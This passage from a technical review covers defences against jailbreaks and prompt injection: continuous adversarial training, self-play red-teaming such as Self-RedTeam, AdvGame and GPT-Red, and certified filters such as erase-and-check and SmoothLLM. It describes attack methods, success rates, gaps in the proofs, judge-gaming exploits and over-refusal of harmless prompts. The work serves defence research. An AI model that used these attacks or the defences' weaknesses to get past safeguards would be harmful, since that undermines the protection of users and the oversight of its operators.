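The small perturbations used in training do not meet this condition. If the embeddings of two unrelated tokens are equally long and nearly at right angles, as random vectors with thousands of entries usually are, the distance between them is about 1.4 times their length, or 14 to 28 times the limit $\varepsilon$ in CAT. The permitted region around a request will therefore usually contain no other prompt. It also excludes prompts with more tokens than the request, which rules out added token strings and most role-play. An attack without a size limit can cover all these prompts, but this kind of attack succeeded on every request in the tests by Schwinn and Geisler. Even inside the small region, ten gradient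 steps find a strong attack but do not prove that no stronger one exists.

The case for CAT therefore rests on experiments. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. In Zhang and Birrell's tests, GCG succeeded against Llama 2 on 32.5% of requests both before and after they trained the model with CAT.

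Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical explanation of why training against attacks on embeddings also protects against attacks on the prompt. They study in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. In their model, a prompt contains $N$ points with their values, all following a hidden linear rule, and a very simple transformer has to predict the value of one more point. The transformer first multiplies each point by an embedding matrix $W$. During training, the attacker may move each embedded point by up to $\varepsilon$. After training, a new attacker may move the last $M$ points by up to $\rho$ before they are embedded.

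The expected squared error $\mathcal{R}$ under the new attack then satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}\le\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained matrix $W$, which measure how much it stretches different directions. The proof assumes linear attention, normally distributed data, a particular choice of starting weights, and embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. It also assumes that training minimises an upper bound on the real loss, because the real one is too hard to analyse.

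A larger $\varepsilon$ in training lowers the bound, and Fu and Wang conclude that this explains why CAT works. The explanation has gaps. Changing $\varepsilon$ may also change the singular values, because they belong to the trained matrix. Raising $\varepsilon$ does not reduce the constant at the end of the bound. And $\varepsilon$ matters only if it is comparable to the smallest singular value. With $\sigma_{\min}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, for example, it changes the denominator by less than a thousandth of a percent. The new attacker also has a size limit $\rho$, which jailbreaks do not.

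The bound is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss, $\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the mean singular value, and call the result ER-CAT. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the ASR averaged over their six attacks. The second measures usefulness as the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older model, adjusted for length.

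| Model | Original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% / 76.9% | 7.6% / 36.7% | 10.9% / 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% / 91.0% | 4.9% / 15.8% | 5.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% / 86.7% | 12.4% / 67.5% | 5.7% / 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% / 86.0% | 2.1% / 45.7% | 2.5% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% / 91.1% | 12.5% / 77.1% | 9.0% / 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7% / 64.0% | 6.1% / 41.8% | 6.3% / 40.4% |

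CAT clearly protects against real prompts here, including PAIR's, but it often makes the model much less useful. ER-CAT recovers much of that usefulness on Vicuna and some on Mistral, and it makes Llama 2 and Qwen more robust with little loss of usefulness. On Gemma it is slightly worse than CAT in both robustness and usefulness, and on Llama 3.1 it reduces usefulness by another 16 points without improving robustness.

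It is also uncertain whether the penalty caused the gains. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight alone would tend to make a model more useful. They found that varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect on robustness or usefulness.

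## What changes when attacker and defender are trained together?

The attacks in the previous section adapt to the model's current weights, but the procedure that finds them never improves. A second language model can instead be trained as the attacker. It writes jailbreaks in ordinary language and is rewarded for the ones that work, while the defender trains against them. The attacker can apply what it learns from one request to the next, so it can write a new attack without a new search.

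The attacker and the defender are both trained with reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores the text a model produces and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the judge, so the objective can use the judge's score for the whole completion instead of a surrogate loss.

### Zero-sum games, other games and equilibria

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, and non-zero-sum otherwise. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

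In this invented example, the attacker either disguises a harmful request or writes confusing text, and the defender can prepare for only one of the two. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff first.

| Attacker's move | Defender prepares for disguises | Defender prepares for confusing text |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised request | Refusal: 0, 0 | Harmful answer: 1, −1 |
| Confusing text | Gibberish: 1, −1 | Sensible answer: 0, 0 |

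This game is zero-sum. No single cell is an equilibrium, because one player can always gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds, and a quarter of the rounds end in a harmful answer.

Now suppose the attacker's payoff from gibberish is zero, so the bottom-left cell becomes 0, −1. The game is no longer zero-sum, and the top-left cell is an equilibrium with no harmful answers. The defender learns a different behavior even though only the attacker's payoff changed.

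### Self-RedTeam

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to look different, and the defender answers the rewritten request. In each role, the model first reasons in text that the other role does not see. A judge model, WildGuard, then decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

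The defender gains or loses one reward for the harmfulness of its answer and another for refusing or answering correctly. If each is worth 1, its total is:

| Prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of these numbers, so it can gain by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request as well as by getting it to produce harmful output. The defender therefore cannot win by refusing everything. Two further rewards keep the attacker's rewrites faithful to the original request and both roles' output in the right format.

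The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, raises the probability of outputs that score above average for their role and penalises drift from the original model. Liu and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A typical run took two to four hours on four GPUs.

Their guarantee concerns a simpler game with a single score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. A harmful completion scores −1, a plain refusal scores 0, and no other harmless completion scores below 0. The attacker's strategy $\pi_A$ chooses prompts and the defender's strategy $\pi_D$ chooses completions:

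$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The theorem states that if $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then $r(x,\pi_D^*(x))\ge 0$ for every prompt $x$, so every response is safe.

Suppose the equilibrium defender gave a harmful completion to some prompt. An attacker who always sent that prompt would keep the defender's score at −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

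This covers prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, since the attacker could switch to them. However, the proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. If the defender samples its completions, the same argument shows only that its *average* score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that gives a perfect harmless answer half the time and a harmful one half the time averages 0, so the theorem allows a harmful reachability $H$ of up to 50% on some prompts. Scoring harm at $-K$ instead of −1 would lower the limit to $1/(K+1)$, so a limit of 0.1% needs a penalty of 999.

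The rewards used in training also depart from the theorem's assumptions. In the table above, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge considers harmless scores 0, the same as a refusal. The theorem assumes that a harmful answer scores lower than a refusal, which is true only if the reward for harmlessness outweighs the reward for correct refusals.

### Does the learning attacker help?

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a static set of prompts. They also trained both versions on ordinary good answers to keep the models useful. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the original model, then after training on the static prompts, then after self-play.

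| Model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | Hand-written role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 / 65.5 / 53.9% | 36.5 / 30.0 / 24.5% | 26.5 / 19.3 / 17.8% | 51.7 / 32.8 / 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9% | 30.3 / 20.2 / 17.9% | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1% | 39.0 / 21.4 / 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2% | 16.9 / 12.2 / 8.0% | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4% | 21.7 / 10.4 / 10.6% |
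| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4% | 23.7 / 10.2 / 9.4% | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4% | 54.0 / 23.0 / 23.9% |

Static training accounts for most of the improvement on Llama and for at least half of it in most other cells. Self-play adds the most on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests, and nothing on hand-written role-play. The static training set seems to have contained only plain requests. If so, part of the gain from self-play may come from training on rewritten requests of any kind rather than from an attacker that learns.

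The ordinary answers help keep the model useful. Before training, the 14B model's answers beat GPT-4o's in 37% of comparisons. After training, the figure was 21% without the ordinary answers and 38% with them. But including them made the model easier to attack, raising the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to the 37.2% in the table.

### AdvGame

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject the zero-sum form because the attacker can win too easily by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. The defender then gets little practice against real jailbreaks. They also object to using one model for both roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe.

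Their method, AdvGame, therefore trains two separate models with different goals:

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Steer away from the request and offer safe, related information | Get a compliant answer |
| Harmless | Give a compliant answer | Get the defender to steer away |

The attacker gains nothing from gibberish in either row. It also loses any comparison in which only the competing prompt kept the meaning of the original request.

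A judge model compares two outputs and picks the better one, because language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them one by one. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the defender minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

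where $p_0$ is the original model and $\beta=0.1$ sets how strongly training holds the defender to it. The attacker minimises the same loss over pairs of prompts. To steady the training, a running average of each model's recent weights generates the prompts and answers.

Paulus and colleagues show that this game has exactly one equilibrium if the models can choose their output freely for each input. With $R$ as the defender's reward, the defender's side of the equilibrium is

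$$p^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

This gives a limit on harm. If every harmless completion has a reward at least $\Delta$ above every harmful one, and $H_0$ is the original model's chance of harm on the prompt, then

$$\frac{H^*}{1-H^*}\;\le\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{H_0}{1-H_0}$$

With $\Delta=1$, the odds of harm fall by a factor of about 22,000. A prompt that worked 90% of the time on the original model would work about 0.04% of the time, but one that worked 99.99% of the time could still work 31% of the time. The equilibrium therefore doesn't set one limit $\varepsilon$ for all prompts.

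A real defender cannot always give the ideal answer, because the reward depends on the original request and the defender receives only the rewritten prompt. If a harmful and a harmless request lead to the same rewritten prompt, no defender can give the ideal answer to both.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as defenders. This table gives the ASR of attacks run directly against each trained model:

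| Attack | Qwen: original / Self-RedTeam / AdvGame | Llama: original / Self-RedTeam / AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 / 37.2 / 7.2% | 42.5 / 23.7 / 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8 / 40.3 / 10.0% | 49.0 / 34.5 / 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6 / 23.4 / 25.3% | 42.8 / 25.3 / 24.4% |
| AdvGame's attacker, best of ten tries | 55.6 / 40.9 / 11.3% | 34.4 / 15.9 / 9.7% |

AdvGame does far better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, but these results come from AdvGame's own developers. Liu and colleagues measured a lower PAIR success rate, 18.5%, against their own Qwen 7B model trained with Self-RedTeam, though their rate for the original model was also lower.

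Paulus and colleagues then removed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Hand-written role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns the output format but not to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The untrained attacker still rewrites every request, so this comparison is a cleaner test of what training the attacker adds than the one in Self-RedTeam. Training the attacker halves the ASR on WildJailbreak but barely changes it on HarmBench. The judge's design and the stability of training matter more than whether the attacker learns.

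### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied the idea on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against several defenders. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

GPT-Red is mainly a tool for prompt injection, a different problem from jailbreaking. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect one, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. The attacker might do this to make the model send out private data, for example. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, including ones about weapons and self-harm, but less than on prompt injection.

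For indirect attacks, GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unprotected files. It has black-box access to the defender and can test drafts on it a limited number of times, often seeing how probable the defender's tokens were. A round of training then runs as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place to insert the attack.
2. GPT-Red tests and revises its drafts, then submits one.
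3. Automatic checks give it a reward of 0 if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

In jailbreak tasks, the attacker's reward depends on how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. Checks reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a translation, because the answer would give the attacker no new information.

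The best evidence that the attacker's learning helps is a controlled experiment on direct prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues trained a small defender against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, or an attacker that learned. The defender trained against the learning attacker became robust to held-out attacks fastest and ended up the most robust to them.

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red, which it keeps internal, to train GPT-5.6, a released model. It had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. Before GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described similar automated attacks on its browser agent.

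Robustness to attacks held out of the training improved a great deal:

- GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had no training against GPT-Red or its predecessors.
- On the strongest of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, and on kinds of task left out of the robustness training, GPT-5.6's success rate at resisting rose above 50% and reached 89% in the best case.
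- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 afresh in scenarios from a public competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time.
- GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for that competition, once the researchers corrected a grading error.

The Hacker News (2026) also reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injection. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. They also measure only prompt injection, so they are weak evidence of how often a jailbreak gets GPT-5.6 to produce harmful content. OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the model to address that risk.

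### Which attackers does an equilibrium cover?

Liu and colleagues' theorem covers every prompt because it assumes that the attacker can send every prompt, which a trained attacker cannot do. For example, AdvGame penalises the attacker for writing text that its original model would be unlikely to write. If the original model would produce a particular string of twenty tokens once in $10^{90}$ tries, an attacker that always sends it loses about 21 points of reward. A successful attack gains only about 4.6 points if the judge prefers successful attacks 99% of the time, so using such a string lowers the attacker's total reward.

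Paulus and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately. They propose stopping unreadable attacks with a separate filter that detects improbable text. Without such a filter, GCG succeeded about a quarter of the time against both of their models.

Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so its attack set also excludes conversations. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a request over several turns, succeeded on 76% to 88% of requests against the original Qwen models and still succeeded on 62% to 80% after self-play.

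A defender can only learn from attacks that the attacker finds during training, and an attacker with too little variety finds few. It can miss even readable single prompts. Hand-written role-play succeeded 49.3% of the time on the original Llama and 42.0% after AdvGame training.

Liu and colleagues measured the variety of attacks using a list of 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender wrapped the request in a detailed story in 86% of its prompts. When attacker and defender were trained together through self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, but five of the 35 still made up 99% of the prompts.

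Wallace and colleagues saw the same narrowing when GPT-Red trained against a single defender, even though that defender was also learning. Adding more defenders helped because they had different weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its target.

Using one model for both roles can weaken the attacker, because the model may refuse to write attacks. When Self-RedTeam used Llama 3.1, the attacker refused 25% of requests to write an attack, apparently because the model's safety training carried over into that role. With Qwen models, it refused about 0.1% or less.

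### Does the training converge?

None of the three papers shows that training reaches an equilibrium, where the defender would withstand every attacker, and Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee it. In their training runs, the defender learned to beat the attacker it trained with, eventually giving harmless answers nearly 100% of the time, but the prepared jailbreaks in WildJailbreak still succeeded between 21% and 54% of the time, depending on the model.

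A levelled-off training curve would show only that small changes to the weights have stopped helping. The attacker trained with AdvGame's defender still succeeds on about a tenth of requests when it has ten tries.

The choice of training algorithm also affects stability. When Paulus and colleagues replaced DPO with GRPO, a method that learns from numerical scores, the rewards on Qwen fluctuated widely and the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.9%. They leave open whether better tuning would fix this.

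In one of the GPT-Red experiments, the attacker's success fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found a new one. Later versions of the attacker were generally better against all versions of the defender, which suggests lasting progress rather than a cycle in which old strategies are forgotten. Both sides kept improving, so they had not reached an equilibrium, where neither could find a better strategy.

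### False refusals and the judge's mistakes

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both reward the attacker for provoking false refusals, but this teaches the defender to avoid them only if the attacker is good at provoking them. On harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, AdvGame reduced the share that Llama answered from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's share fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's larger drop to its weaker attacker, which found too few of the harmless prompts that a cautious model would refuse.

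Private reasoning also helped reduce refusals of harmless prompts in Self-RedTeam. Without it, jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded 2.4% of the time on Llama, but the model answered 53% of the harmless lookalikes. With both private reasoning and the ordinary answers in the training, jailbreaks succeeded 21.4% of the time and the model answered 94% of the lookalikes. LifelongSA, an earlier method that trains attacker and defender in alternation, kept attack success below 2% on every test that Paulus and colleagues ran, but answered 11% of the harmless lookalikes.

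The results of these games also depend on the judge. The theorem defines a response as safe if the judge scores it at least 0, so a harmful answer that the judge misses counts as safe even at a perfect equilibrium. Training can make such errors more common, because both players earn rewards from the judge's mistakes. When AdvGame's judge scored answers one at a time, both players' rewards went up while the defender became easier to jailbreak.

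To check whether the gains came from quirks of one judge, Liu and colleagues trained a model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. It did better on eight of eleven safety measures than the model trained with WildGuard, so the gains do not seem to come from such quirks, although the two judges could still make some of the same mistakes.

Attackers can also exploit exact rules. In one of GPT-Red's training tasks, the defender had to avoid Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a successful attack.

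## What can be proved when the attacker may change only part of the prompt?

Training against a live attacker prepares a model only for the attacks that the attacker finds. A certificate is a proved bound on a model's behaviour that holds for every attack in a stated set, including attacks that nobody has tried. Proofs are easiest when the harmful request stays in the prompt and the attacker can make only a small change, such as adding twenty tokens at the end, as GCG does. One method covers all of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible strings with 21 checks.

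### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. The method places a safety filter, a program that labels prompts harmful or safe, in front of the model. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to $d$ erased tokens. If it flags any of these versions as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

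Suppose the filter flags the plain request $g$, and an attacker appends a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. Once the procedure has erased as many tokens as $\alpha$ contains, only $g$ is left, so the filter flags it and the system rejects the prompt. This holds regardless of how the attacker chose $\alpha$, how much compute the search took or which model the filter protects.

Some filters are random and flag $g$ only with a probability $p(g)$. The system then rejects the attacked prompt with at least that probability, which limits the harmful reachability of filter and model together:

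$$H(x,g)\le 1-p(g)\quad\text{for every } x=g+\alpha \text{ with } |\alpha|\le d$$

This is the strongest guarantee from earlier, with $\varepsilon$ equal to the filter's error on the plain request. Kumar and colleagues could therefore measure the certified detection rate without running any attacks. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned on 400 of the requests, flagged all of the other 120.

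When the DistilBERT filter is used alone, a version of GCG aimed at it reduces its detection rate to zero with 12 added tokens. Having the filter also check copies of the prompt with tokens erased restores the rate to 100%, because the attacker has to get every copy past the filter, while the defender needs only one to be flagged. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same copies could certify only strings of at most $d/2$ tokens.

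### The cost of checking every copy

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. A typical AdvBench request has about 16 tokens, so with 20 added tokens the prompt has 36. With $d=20$, the counts are:

| What the attacker may add | What the procedure erases | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| A string at the end | Up to 20 tokens from the end | 21 |
| One string anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | 531 |
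| Tokens scattered anywhere | Every set of up to 20 tokens | About 55 billion |

At a million checks per second, the last case would take 15 hours for one prompt. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the number of checks grows like $d$ in the first case, $nd$ in the second and $n^d$ in the third. If the attacker may insert $k$ separate strings, it grows like $(nd)^k$. With DistilBERT, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for one inserted string of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

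Each check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged one text in a thousand and its errors were independent, 531 checks would reject 41% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlap because the copies are similar. DistilBERT, which was trained on shortened harmless prompts, still accepted 98% of the harmless test prompts when the procedure erased blocks of up to 30 tokens. However, ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and the published examples are about topics that are easy to recognize as harmless, such as Halloween folklore and solar energy.

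The guarantee makes some false refusals unavoidable. The system must reject every prompt that consists of a flagged request and up to $d$ other tokens, even if those tokens make the prompt harmless. For example, a moderator who pastes in a user's flagged request and asks in at most $d$ tokens whether it breaks the rules would get a refusal.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the copies. This caught more than 90% of GCG's prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but it provides no certificate, because the sample may leave out the one copy that equals the request.

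### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing, which certifies image classifiers by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking a vote. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the answers judged safe.

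This works against GCG because a few wrong characters usually break its strings. The certificate turns this observation into an assumption: an attack string is $k$-unstable if it fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change, and works whenever fewer do. If $\alpha$ now stands for the probability that one altered copy resists the attack, the number $R$ of resisting copies follows a binomial distribution, and the vote resists with probability

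$$P(R\ge N/2)=\sum_{j\ge N/2}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

With nine copies, the vote resists with probability 0.98 when $\alpha=0.8$ but only 0.27 when $\alpha=0.4$, which is worse than a single copy. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps the defender only when $\alpha>1/2$.

The value of $\alpha$ follows from $k$. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, $m_S$ of which belong to the attack string, and the defence changes $M$ characters at random. The number $X$ that fall within the attack string then has the distribution

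$$P(X=i)=\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}$$

and $\alpha$ is roughly $P(X\ge k)$. It is slightly lower because a random replacement sometimes equals the old character. The attacks on Llama 2 had 168 characters on average, 96 of them in the attack string. If $k=8$ and the defence changes 10% of the characters, $\alpha$ is about 0.79. At 5% it is below 0.01, because all eight changes would have to land in the attack string, and the vote would almost always fail. To choose $q$, a defender therefore has to know how fragile the attack is.

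The binomial formula is proved, but it assumes that the attacker's string is $k$-unstable, which the defender can't enforce or fully check. SmoothLLM's certificate therefore covers only $k$-unstable strings, whereas erase-and-check covers every string up to a certain length. Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying", and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* restated the certificate in 2025 under the same assumption.

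An attacker could search for a string that still works after random changes. GCG can't do this directly because it needs gradients, and a vote over randomly altered text has none. Robey and colleagues instead optimised strings against a similar defence that alters tokens rather than characters, and found them no more effective than ordinary GCG strings. This is evidence against only one adaptive attack.

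In experiments on JailbreakBench, using ten copies of each prompt, each with 5% of its characters changed, lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%. PAIR writes readable prompts, which a language model can still understand after a few typing errors. Its success rate fell only from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

The typing errors also worsen the model's answers to harmless prompts. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's score fell from 77.4% to 66.1% when the defence changed 5% of the characters at random positions, and to 71.9% when it changed one continuous stretch. The defence used 20 copies of each prompt to get these scores, so it also needed 20 times the usual computation.

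### A certificate fitted to measured attacks

Real attacks don't all stop working after a fixed number of changed characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, altered GCG and PAIR prompts for two models with 7 billion parameters and found that the success rate declines gradually and levels off above zero. They describe it with the curve

$$\text{ASR}(i)\approx a\,e^{-bi}+c$$

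where $i$ is the number of changed characters. For GCG on Llama 2, the fit gives $a=0.292$, $b=0.376$ and $c=0.013$.

Their certificate assumes only that an attack string is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable, meaning that it succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. They then prove that

$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,P(X\ge k)$$

and put this into the same binomial formula. With $\varepsilon=0$ the result is the original certificate. They also correct a misprint in the 2023 formula for $\alpha$, which has $M$ in place of $m_S$ in the first binomial coefficient.

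In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a company wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 with probability 95% and accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$. The curve falls below 5% at $k=6$. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string, changing 10% of the characters gives $\alpha\ge0.93$. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula two would resist with probability 99.5%, because a tie counts as resistance.

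This figure is probably too optimistic. $\varepsilon$ is defined for a single attack string, but the curve averages over many prompts. The average could be 5% because every string succeeds on 5% of its altered copies, in which case voting helps a great deal. But it could also be that one string in twenty still works after every change, and then adding copies could not raise the defence's success rate above 95%.

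$\varepsilon$ must also be measured separately for each model and attack. PAIR's success declined more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher rate. The certificate does not describe PAIR's prompts well, because PAIR rewrites the whole request and leaves no separate attack string. Under the threat model, the attacker also does not adapt to the altered copies, so a new attack designed to work despite the alterations could have a much larger $\varepsilon$.

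### Certified semantic smoothing

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents certified semantic smoothing, which hides whole tokens instead of changing characters. The method leaves the system's own instructions intact and shows the model a random subset of the user's tokens. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote between refusing and complying. Because models cope badly with missing words, a fine-tuning step called noise-augmented alignment tuning first trains the model to respond correctly to partial prompts.

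This approach needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is. Let the user's text have $n$ tokens, of which each copy shows $s$, and let the attacker replace $r$ of them. A copy contains none of the replaced tokens with probability

$$\rho=\binom{n-r}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

In that case it is identical to a copy of the original prompt, and the model treats it in the same way. At worst, the attacker controls the outcome on all the other copies. If $p_A$ is the probability of the majority response on the original prompt and $p_B$ that of the other response, the proof shows that the vote cannot change as long as

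$$p_A-p_B>2(1-\rho)$$

The published theorem uses a weaker condition, $p_A-p_B>1-2\rho$, which is wrong. A counterexample is a model that always refuses unless it sees one particular trigger word. If each copy shows 70% of the tokens, an attacker who puts in that word gets a harmful answer on 70% of the copies and wins the vote, even though $p_A-p_B$ was 1 on the original prompt and the published condition requires only 0.4.

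Since $p_A-p_B$ is at most 1, the correct condition requires $\rho$ to be above one half. That limits how many replaced tokens the method can certify at each setting:

| Share of tokens shown | Most replaced tokens the proof allows | Median number reported | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 68.3% |

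Cheng and colleagues recommend showing 70% of the tokens, but at that setting the proof cannot certify against even one replaced token. Showing fewer tokens makes a certificate possible but makes the model much less useful. The proof also covers only replacements that keep the prompt the same length, although the paper's threat model includes insertions and deletions. GCG's strings add tokens, so the certificate does not cover them at any setting.

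The measured results do not depend on the theorem. On Llama 3 8B, with 70% of the tokens shown, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, TAP's from 68.9% to 0.8% and AutoDAN's from 72.1% to 1.5%. If these figures are reliable, the method is a strong empirical defence. But the paper gives two very different figures for usefulness at this setting, 94.1% in the main comparison and 67.9% in the table of settings, and calls both MMLU accuracy.

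### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that randomly changes characters or words in copies of the prompt. Because altered text confuses models, the defence then tries to repair each copy by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing, translating or summarising it. The model answers the repaired copies and a judge counts the refusals. If most answers comply, the system answers the original prompt, so harmless users don't get a reply to a garbled question.

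The theorem applies to any vote of this kind. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability $\alpha$, the vote refuses with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ provided that

$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac1\epsilon}$$

For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, the bound requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but by the exact binomial formula about 0.70 is enough.

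The proof does not show that $\alpha$ reaches either value for a given attack. Lin and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ rises at least in proportion to the share of the text that the defence changes. They call the rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it can't guarantee a minimum rise. They also assume that repairing the text makes $\alpha$ rise faster. This is plausible for GCG, because paraphrasing removes its gibberish, but a readable jailbreak may still work after paraphrasing.

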